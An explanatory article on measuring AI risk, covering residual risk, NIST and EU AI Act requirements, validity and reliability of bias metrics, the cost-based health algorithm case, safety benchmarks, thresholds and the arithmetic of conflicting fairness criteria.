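# Measuring and monitoring AI risks in practice: bias and robustness metrics, and how audits test controls

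## What it means to measure AI risk before and after controls

Measuring AI risk means estimating, from test results and records of use, how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Organisations do this for systems that help make decisions about people, in hiring or lending for instance, and for language models, which write text in response to users' prompts. They usually have to measure at least twice, first on the system as built and again after adding safeguards, to find out how much risk remains. Regulators and customers mostly care about the remaining risk, which is harder to measure because a safeguard can do well in a test and then fail in daily use, or be switched off for months without anyone noticing.

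### Two invented systems

The vocabulary is easier to pin down on examples, and two invented ones will do.

A company uses a model to screen 1,500 applications for similar jobs, 1,000 from people in group A and 500 from people in group B. (The groups could be men and women, or two ethnic groups; the arithmetic is the same.) The model scores each application. Applicants who score above a cut-off go to a recruiter, and everyone else gets a rejection email. The worry is that the screen rejects qualified people from one group more often than from the other.

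The assistant is a language model that answers a million requests a month from the public, nearly all of them harmless. A few people want help with something dangerous, such as making a poison or breaking into an ex-partner's email. A second, smaller model, called an output filter, checks each draft answer before the user sees it and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

The two systems fail on very different scales. If the assistant fails on one request in 100,000, it fails ten times a month, and a test of a few hundred requests would probably miss the problem. The hiring screen has only 1,500 cases, so failures that rare are not a concern there. But if it passes group B at a rate four percentage points lower than it should, 20 people lose their chance at a job.

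### The terms, and how they form a cycle

Harm is damage to people or to things they depend on, such as an injury, a lost job or a wiped database. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a "serious incident" more narrowly. The definition includes deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool can cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone. The same article defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

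Inherent risk is the likelihood and severity of a harm before any control is in place. A control is anything people use to reduce a risk, such as the assistant's filter, a recruiter who rereads rejected applications, a retrained model, or a rule against releasing a new version without a test report. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place, which is roughly the inherent risk multiplied by the share of it that the controls fail to stop.

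Risk "before any control" can mean more than one thing. The assistant's developer has probably trained the language model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training is itself a control. The inherent risk could be that of the model without the filter, or without both the filter and the refusal training. Either baseline is defensible, but the filter will appear to reduce risk far more if the model never refuses. Anyone who reports a reduction in risk should therefore state which controls they removed to get the starting figure.

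A metric is a defined calculation used as a proxy for a property such as fairness or robustness. A threshold is the value of a metric at which a stated action must follow, such as stopping a release if a filter misses more than an agreed share of harmful answers. A value with no required action attached is only a target. A test is a planned trial under known conditions, in which people give the system chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Monitoring means collecting evidence while real people use the system. In an audit, someone who did not build the system checks evidence about it against stated criteria, including whether a control would work as designed and whether staff actually ran it that way.

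For the assistant, the team does these activities in a loop. It sends harmful requests to the model with the filter off and counts the harmful answers. Then it turns the filter on, sends the same requests again, and compares the result with the threshold. If the system passes, the team releases it, watches what users do, and has an auditor review the records from time to time. When users find a phrasing that gets past the filter, or the developer swaps in a new model, the earlier figures no longer apply to the product and the team has to measure again.

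Controls also create new risks, which is another reason to repeat the cycle of measurement and control. A filter that blocks answers about lethal doses will block them for nurses as well as poisoners. If a team counts only the harmful answers that get through, tightening the filter will always improve the score, even if it makes the assistant useless.

### The model, the system and the people

A measurement can cover the model alone, the whole system around it, or the effects on people, and results can be good for one and bad for another. The AI Act itself distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

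To measure the model in the hiring screen, the company could run it on old applications and check how well the scores predict who later did the job well. To measure the system, the company also has to include the cut-off and the recruiter. The same scores can produce a small gap between groups A and B at one cut-off and a large gap at another. And if recruiters look through the rejected applications and advance people who remind them of themselves, the company's hiring becomes less fair even though the model's results don't change.

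Measuring harm to people means finding out how many qualified applicants from group B lost a job they would otherwise have got, and how long they were out of work. The company can hardly ever do this, because it loses track of rejected applicants and never learns how they would have performed. It would also need to know what its recruiters would have decided without the software, since a biased screen that replaces more biased recruiters may reduce harm overall.

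The assistant has the same layers. Its developer can measure the bare model by sending it dangerous requests and counting the harmful answers. The system also includes the filter, any limits on accounts, and users who keep rephrasing a blocked request until something gets through, so a test that tries each request once will make the system look safer than it is. Measuring harm would require knowing whether a user acted on an answer and whether a search engine would have given them the same information.

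In the *Executive Summary* (2023) of its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traces AI risks partly to how people use a system, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with and the social setting around it. Testing the model alone covers none of these factors. But model tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and a developer can run them before anyone has built a product on the model. Evidence about harm to people comes late and has many gaps, but that harm is what everyone wants to prevent. It is therefore probably sensible to measure at every level one can reach, and to state which level each number belongs to.

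### Why multiplying two ratings does not measure risk

Many organisations keep a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong. Staff rate each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings to get a score between 1 and 25. After adding a control, they rate the risk again and call the lower score the residual risk.

Although multiplying a likelihood rating by a severity rating resembles the legal definition of risk, which combines probability and severity, the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication would be right for actual probabilities and losses. For example, a 10% chance of losing €1 million is an expected loss of €100,000.

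Suppose that staff rate unfair rejections by the hiring screen at likelihood 4 and severity 3, for a score of 4 × 3 = 12. They rate a usable poison recipe from the assistant at likelihood 2 and severity 5, for a score of 10, so the hiring screen ranks as the bigger risk. If they relabel the severity levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 3, 10, 100, the order stays the same, so the new labels represent the staff's judgement as well as the old ones did. The hiring screen still scores 12, but the poison recipe now scores 200 and ranks as the bigger risk, although neither system has changed.

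A defender of the register could reply that the levels do have definite meanings, and that each step stands for a tenfold increase. That is a reasonable way to build a scale, but then multiplying is the wrong operation. If likelihood level *l* means a probability proportional to 10^*l*, and severity level *s* means a loss proportional to 10^*s*, the expected loss is proportional to

10^*l* × 10^*s* = 10^(*l* + *s*)

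and the ratings should be added. A risk rated 1 and 5 has the same expected loss as one rated 3 and 3, because both pairs add up to 6. The register scores them 5 and 9.

The problem gets worse when people use the scores to judge a control. Suppose likelihood 2 covers a yearly chance between 1% and 10%, likelihood 3 covers 10% to 30%, and the severity is always 4. One control cuts the chance of harm from 9% to 2%, a fall of more than three-quarters, but the score stays at 8. Another cuts the chance from 11% to 9%, a fall of less than a fifth, and the score drops from 12 to 8. A manager who relied on the register would pay for the weaker control and cancel the stronger one.

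Ratings help people decide what to look at first, usually before there is any data. A rough ranking by people who know the system is better than none, but it is still a record of opinion. A measurement would be a count of failures over a stated number of attempts, for a named version of the system under stated conditions, with a margin of error.

### Who asks for the measurements

The main US reference is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under *Measure*, organisations choose metrics for the risks they have identified, starting with the most significant, and record which risks they will not or cannot measure. They should also set acceptable limits for the system's performance and compare its performance before and after deployment.

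NIST advises organisations to reassess regularly whether their metrics are still appropriate and their existing controls still work, using reports of errors and of effects on the communities concerned. It also recommends involving people who were not front-line developers of the system. Its advice on checking external validity, meaning whether a result from one setting holds in another, is easy to skip, but organisations probably shouldn't, because a hiring screen tested on sales jobs may behave quite differently on engineering jobs.

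NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST plans to update the detailed guidance after the framework itself. The existing guidance recommends breaking results down by race, age and gender, and it is unclear whether NIST will keep that advice. NIST has also added a 2026 report on monitoring deployed systems. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left to future work whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. Following the framework therefore shows that a company has made an effort, but not yet that its risks are lower.

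The EU's AI Act makes similar expectations law for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers (the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name) to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life, using what they learn from monitoring. They must design risks out as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't define acceptable risk numerically, but it requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, which at least prevents them from choosing the thresholds after seeing the results.

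Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate level", and must keep this up for their whole life. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a robustness figure. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks whose development the Commission is to encourage. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

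The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after release, so they can check whether the systems still comply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan.

Most of this is not yet binding. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, moving the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Annex III includes employment, as the National Law Review notes, so the duties will apply to the hiring screen from December 2027. The assistant is a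 general chatbot, so the high-risk duties don't apply to it unless someone puts it to a listed use.

The new dates apply to Articles 9 and 15. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 72, but that article's purpose is to check compliance with requirements that start later, so in practice providers have little to monitor against until then. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

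The same amendment deals with a practical obstacle to measuring bias. The hiring company cannot compare groups A and B without knowing who belongs to each, and if the groups are ethnic, European data protection law treats that information as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary, safeguards are in place, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

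Companies often use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, to show customers in any country that they manage AI risks. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, choose controls, monitor and measure how well these arrangements work, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The standard sets no pass mark for fairness or robustness, so buyers still have to ask a certified company for its test results.

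## Choosing what to measure and setting the limit

Laws and standards mostly leave organisations to choose their own metrics and thresholds. For example, a company that worries its hiring screen may be unfair has to decide what it means by "unfair" and how unfair the screen would have to be before it stops using it. It should write down both decisions before testing the screen.

### From a worry to a number

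A metric specification is a written record of what an organisation will measure, how it will do so, and what staff must do if the result is bad. For the hiring screen, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Qualified applicants from groups A and B have the same chance of reaching a recruiter |
| People and decisions | Everyone who applies for the listed jobs; only the screen's decision counts, not later interviews or offers |
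| Unit of analysis | One person; if someone applied several times, only the first application counts |
| Data source | Randomly chosen recent applications, which two recruiters judge as qualified or not without seeing names, groups, scores or the screen's decision |
| Formula | True positive rate for group A minus true positive rate for group B |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
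| Threshold | An estimated gap of 5 percentage points in either direction |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who has the authority to switch the screen off |
| Action on breach | Recruiters read every application the screen rejects until a new test gives a gap below 5 points |

The true positive rate here is the share of qualified applicants whom the screen passes. Suppose the two recruiters keep reading until they have found 100 qualified people from each group, and that the screen passed 80 of them from group A and 70 from group B. The gap is 80% − 70% = 10 percentage points. Its standard error is

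√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 22 points.

The estimate is twice the threshold, but the data are also compatible with no gap. A manager who likes the software will want to wait for more evidence, but the specification already applies the threshold to the estimate, so the company has to act now. Under this rule, the company will sometimes pay recruiters for extra reading when nothing is wrong. But if it acted only when the interval excluded zero, a test of this size would miss a true ten-point gap more often than not, and that mistake would harm the applicants.

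NIST also advises organisations to record which metrics they considered but didn't use, and why they chose the others. This makes it harder to pick a metric just because it gives a flattering result.

The most contestable entry is the property, because people can mean many things by "fair". *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates four levels, adapted from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is the explicit definition someone chooses from those meanings. Measurement instruments are the procedures for applying that definition, such as the instructions to the two recruiters, and measurements are the numbers they produce. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight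 to an instrument, so nobody can tell which meaning the number reflects.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might decide to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and count how often a language model compares one of these groups to an animal, an object or a disease. A colleague might point out that this definition omits slurs, and people with disabilities might add that it omits calling them "inspirational". People can raise these objections without knowing how to program, which is a good reason to write the definition down separately from the code. Similarly, a rejected applicant could dispute the company's idea of "qualified" without understanding confidence intervals.

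### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same answer, and validity is how well a metric tracks the property it stands for. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies both ideas to constructs, which are properties such as fairness or teaching ability that nobody can observe directly. Many US school districts rate teachers by the changes in their pupils' test scores. One experienced New York teacher was rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching almost certainly hadn't changed that much, so the ratings were unreliable.

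AI hiring tools can have the same problem within an afternoon. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) put 572 CVs through four models seven times without changing anything. They compared each run's five-person shortlists with shortlists based on average scores. A typical run with GPT-6 Luna left out 29.6% of the people on the average-score shortlists, and a typical run with GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18.3%.

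A conventional reliability statistic would not have revealed this. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) cites a standard from psychological testing under which a reliability of 0.80 is enough for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals need at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. In the CV study, agreement between runs was 0.942 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.987 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol exceeds even the preferred 0.95, yet nearly a fifth of its shortlist depends on the run. A small change in score can decide whether someone near the cut-off is shortlisted, and the models' coarse scores produce many ties there. It is therefore better to check the reliability of the decision than that of the score.

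Noise also makes bias harder to measure. When Ul Haq and colleagues added names or demographic details to the CVs, between 24.5% and 50.0% of the candidates in GPT-6 Luna's original top five lost their places. Rerunning the model on unchanged CVs had displaced about 30%, so an auditor relying on a single run could easily mistake noise for bias or miss real bias.

Perfect repeatability is not enough either. Another model in the study, Laya, gave identical results in all seven runs, yet adding a name or a demographic detail removed between 12% and 24% of its top-five candidates. This happened with male and White names too, so much of the effect probably comes from adding any text at all, even though the added text is irrelevant to the job. Similarly, Rhea and colleagues found that Crystal, a tool that predicts job applicants' personalities, frequently gave the same résumé different scores when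 they submitted it as a PDF and as plain text.

The specification for the hiring screen has its own validity problem, because a screen that passed people at random would have no gap between the groups, apart from chance, and would look fair. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calls this the "illusion of neutrality". He audited eight AI platforms used to assess résumés and found that several of the apparently less biased ones could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

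The company therefore needs a second metric for whether the screen can recognise good applicants. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) uses pairs of résumés in which one is deliberately stronger, and defines validity as

(number of pairs in which the stronger résumé scores higher) / (total number of pairs)

A screen that scores at random gets about 0.5. Pairs of equally good candidates are also worth including, and the right response to them is to decline to choose. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that models don't reliably decline in these cases.

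### An algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

The best-known case of an invalid measure in this field comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use software to find suitable patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, scores and the outcome it predicted, as well as the patients' health records.

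The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for it.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race, on the assumption that patients with high costs are the ones who need help. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with costs would have found very little wrong.

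The researchers then compared the same scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to care and worse treatment by the health system. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore understated their needs.

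To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% comes from this swap, though people sometimes quote it as the result of replacing cost with a better target. The researchers also trained new algorithms on different targets, which produced smaller differences. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black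 patients in the highest-risk group and raised that group's share of all active chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers tried a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

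The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Doctors can record only the conditions they find, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9. The count may therefore understate how ill they were, and if it does, the true gap was larger.

Jacobs and Wallach use this case to explain several aspects of validity. Content validity means a measure covers the relevant parts of a property and nothing else. Cost fails this test because it reflects access to care as well as illness. Discriminant validity means a measure doesn't pick up another property by accident, but cost picked up race. Predictive validity means a measure predicts related facts that weren't used to construct it, but patients with the same predicted costs differed in health.

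Other checks would probably have been falsely reassuring. The algorithm had face validity, meaning its results looked plausible, because sicker people do tend to cost more. It would probably also have passed a check of convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same property, because rival products usually targeted cost too. Jacobs and Wallach also include hypothesis validity, which is whether the measurements fit what people already know about the property, and consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the measurements.

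The hiring company has to make the same kind of choice. It could train its screen on supervisors' ratings of past employees, which are easy to get, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that racial and gender biases affect those ratings.

### What benchmarks for language models measure

Developers have no equivalent of medical records against which to check a language model's "harmlessness", so they mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A team of 29 experts reviewed the 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

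Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the articles had a widely agreed definition. About half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence of validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. Usually only one expert assessed each article in depth, and when a second expert reviewed a sample of 46, agreement was moderate. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat imprecise, but a lot of articles would have to be misclassified for the true figure to be much higher than 16%.

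The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of questions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) scored 13 models' answers to the questions in five safety benchmarks, using each benchmark's scoring method on all five sets of answers. ForbiddenQuestions' own method classed 97% of the answers to its questions as unsafe, while the other four methods classed about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers as unsafe.

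Averaging over more runs would not remove these differences, because they are systematic. One method counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, while another requires specific harmful details. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that systematic errors affect validity, while random errors affect reliability. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across the benchmarks Khan and Hadfield-Menell used, but one finance model's rank varied across nine of the 13 positions. A result of "5% unsafe" for the assistant is therefore hard to interpret unless the specification names the questions, the scoring model and the scoring instructions.

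A benchmark's label can mislead as well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the models' rankings on the 48 benchmarks where these were usable. One was BBQ, a common test of social bias. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. General ability may raise many scores at once, so this doesn't prove that BBQ fails to measure bias. But BBQ accuracy alone is weak evidence about a model's bias, and it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

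### Where to set the threshold

A valid metric still needs a threshold. Some thresholds come from the law, such as the US four-fifths rule for comparing selection rates. Legal thresholds are easy to defend and let outsiders compare companies, but few metrics have them. Comparing selection rates also doesn't account for whether the rejected applicants were qualified.

The company could instead require the screen to do at least as well as the recruiters it replaced. It would need to find applications that recruiters sorted before the company used the software, and put them through the same blind review. If qualified people from group B were 15 points less likely to get through under the recruiters, a gap of 10 points is an improvement. This is a sensible minimum but a poor goal, because the more biased the recruiters were, the easier the test is to pass.

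The comparison is also difficult once people have started using the software. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. But they chose with the algorithm's help, so the figures don't show whom they would have chosen without it.

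Expected harm is a better basis for the limit when missing harmful answers and blocking harmless ones can both do serious harm. Suppose the assistant would give 200 harmful answers a month with the filter off, and the filter misses 5% of them, or 10. A stricter setting would miss 2%, or 4, but would block another 3,000 harmless answers. The company would lose 500 harmless answers for each extra harmful one it stopped. The stricter setting is probably worth it if the harmful answers are usable recipes for poison, but probably not if they are mild insults. This method's weakness is that the company has to guess how often users act on harmful answers and how much damage results.

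Managers can also set the limit by stating how much harm they will tolerate. If they accept 10 harmful answers a month and the system produces 200 before filtering, the highest acceptable miss rate is 10 / 200 = 5%. If the number before filtering doubles, a 5% miss rate lets through 20, so the highest acceptable rate has to fall to 2.5%. A tolerance should therefore specify a number of harms as well as a rate. NIST recommends stating what staff should do when a system exceeds its limits, which gives the limits some practical effect. Still, the people who set a tolerance are rarely the people who suffer the harm. For example, qualified applicants from group B might well have chosen a threshold lower than five points for the hiring screen.

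For hiring, it seems reasonable for the company to treat the law and its recruiters' past record as minimum standards, and to set a stricter tolerance after consulting people similar to the applicants. The company should not copy a score cut-off from another system. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports shortlisting cut-offs that vary across language models from 53 to 73 out of 100, and recommends a small pilot study for each job profile.

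### When the objective is wrong

A company can follow all of this advice and still measure the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the health-care algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They worry about audits that begin only after an institution has chosen its objective. Such an audit can turn a political choice about whom to help into a technical target, check the target, and give the choice unearned authority. They call this "bias laundering", though they don't accuse auditors of doing it on purpose.

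They want auditors to establish who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and whether the people affected can contest a decision. An auditor could reasonably reply that clients hire auditors to check a system against agreed criteria, and that an auditor who rewrites the criteria is making policy. But an auditor can still report that a developer has kept no record of why it chose a target such as cost.

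Measurement can do more here than the objection suggests. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with something other than its own target. An auditor can do the same whenever someone has collected separate evidence about the real goal. For the hiring screen, the employer could hire a few randomly chosen applicants whom the screen rejected and see how they do. This is expensive, but it would test both the screen and the recruiters' idea of "qualified".

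Measurement can't determine what the goal should be. If the hospital had wanted only to save money, cost would have been a reasonable target, and the evidence about chronic illness would not have shown otherwise. The objection to that policy would be moral. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part in them.

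## Measuring bias in decisions about people

The specification for the hiring screen compares qualified applicants from groups A and B. A civil-rights lawyer would probably start instead with the share of all applicants from each group who pass the screen, while a recruiter would want to know whether those who pass can do the job. Researchers have turned each of these ideas into a metric, and the metrics often give conflicting results for the same decisions.

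### Four rates from one set of decisions

Suppose the company retrains the screen to remove the ten-point gap, and two recruiters then judge all 1,500 applications without seeing its decisions. A confusion table counts the applications by the screen's decision and the recruiters' judgement. "Selected" means the screen passed the application to a recruiter.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 120 |
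| Qualified but rejected | 100 | 30 |
| Unqualified but selected | 100 | 70 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 280 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 500 |

The base rate, which is the share of a group that is qualified, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Four more rates come from the same counts:

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected / all applicants | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 190 / 500 = 38% |
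| True positive rate | qualified and selected / all qualified | 400 / 500 = 80% | 120 / 150 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified but selected / all unqualified | 100 / 500 = 20% | 70 / 350 = 20% |
| Precision | qualified and selected / all selected | 400 / 500 = 80% | 120 / 190 = 63% |

Demographic parity means equal selection rates. The screen selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points. Its impact ratio, which is group B's selection rate divided by group A's, is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Demographic parity is relevant to the complaint that people from one group rarely get through, whatever the reason. Calculating it doesn't require judging who is qualified, which helps if those judgements are themselves biased. But a company could satisfy it by choosing the best applicants from group A and the same proportion of group B at random.

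Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. It addresses the complaint of a qualified applicant who would have been more likely to pass the screen if they were from group A. The screen now has equal opportunity, so it meets the company's own specification.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, so it also rules out accepting unqualified people from one group at a higher rate than unqualified people from the other. The screen passes this test too. False positives matter more in criminal justice, where a "positive" is a defendant whom software rates as likely to reoffend. A false positive there can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended.

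Predictive parity means equal precision across groups, and the screen fails this test. Among the people it sends to recruiters, 20% of those from group A are unqualified, compared with 37% of those from group B. Recruiters may object that a pass is weaker evidence that someone from group B is qualified. Qualified people from group B also have reason to object, because recruiters who notice the pattern may start to distrust everyone from their group.

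Calibration by group applies a similar idea to the scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off. If the score is meant to be the probability that someone is qualified, calibration requires

P(qualified | score = *s*, group = *g*) = *s*

for every score *s* and every group *g*. Of the applicants who score 0.7, for example, 70% should be qualified in both groups. This answers the complaint that the same score means different things for different people. It is a weak guarantee, though. A screen that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would ignore everything about the applicants except their group.

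All of these metrics compare groups, so a screen can satisfy them and still treat two nearly identical applicants differently. Individual fairness rules this out by requiring similar people to get similar scores. One version is

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *f* is the score, *d* measures how different applicants *x* and *y* are in ways that matter for the job, and *L* limits how quickly scores can change. The difficulty is choosing *d*. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a career break makes two applicants different, and most of the original disagreement about fairness returns in that decision.

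Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Changing the name on a CV is a rough test of this. But someone who had grown up in another group might also have gone to a different school or had different jobs, and a full test would change those too. Working out what to change requires a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives, and experts can reasonably disagree about the model.

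### Why the metrics conflict

The screen's mixed results follow from arithmetic. Selected people are either qualified or unqualified, so if *p* is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR = FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR)

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For the screen, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the 12 points found above. A more accurate screen would have a larger gap. A perfect screen would select everyone who is qualified and nobody else, or 50% of group A and 30% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.60. When base rates differ, a screen can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if its TPR equals its FPR, which makes it no better than random selection at finding qualified people.

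Precision has a similar formula:

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

The share of accepted applicants who are qualified is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80 in group A and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63 in group B. Group B has more unqualified applicants for each qualified one, so with the same error rates, a larger share of its accepted applicants are unqualified.

The company could try to raise group B's precision to 80%. If the screen still selected 120 qualified people from group B, it would have to cut the number of unqualified people it selected from 70 to 30. Group B's false positive rate would then fall to 30 / 350, or about 9%, compared with 20% in group A. This would resolve the recruiters' complaint, but it would make the lawyer's worse, because group B's selection rate would fall to 30% and the impact ratio to 0.60.

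Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend cannot satisfy all the fairness criteria proposed for it if groups reoffend at different rates. She also showed how unequal error rates can lead to harsher treatment of one group.

The question arose from COMPAS, software that gives defendants a risk score. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) reports that Black people had a much higher false positive rate than white people, meaning the software more often wrongly labelled them as high-risk. Yet the scores were calibrated, in that a given score corresponded to about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Critics of COMPAS could therefore accurately cite its error rates while its defenders accurately cited its calibration.

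*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg et al., 2016) proved a related result for scores. It considered three conditions: calibration by group, equal average scores across groups for truly positive people, and equal average scores across groups for truly negative people. The last two conditions are called balance. Checking them can reveal that one group gets consistently lower scores even when the yes-or-no decisions look fair.

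The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of qualified people and *y* the average score of unqualified people, and suppose both are the same in every group. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate *p*, because the scores are accurate probabilities. Therefore

*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*

which rearranges to

(1 − *p*) × *y* = *p* × (1 − *x*)

For group A, where *p* is 0.5, this gives *y* = 1 − *x*. For group B, where *p* is 0.3, it gives *y* = 3/7 × (1 − *x*). Both equations can be true at once only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0.

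The hiring screen shows what goes wrong otherwise. To calibrate its two decisions, the company would have to treat a pass as a score of 0.80 in group A and 0.63 in group B, and a rejection as 0.20 in group A and 0.10 in group B. Qualified people's scores would then average 0.68 in group A and 0.52 in group B, even though the screen passes 80% of them in both groups.

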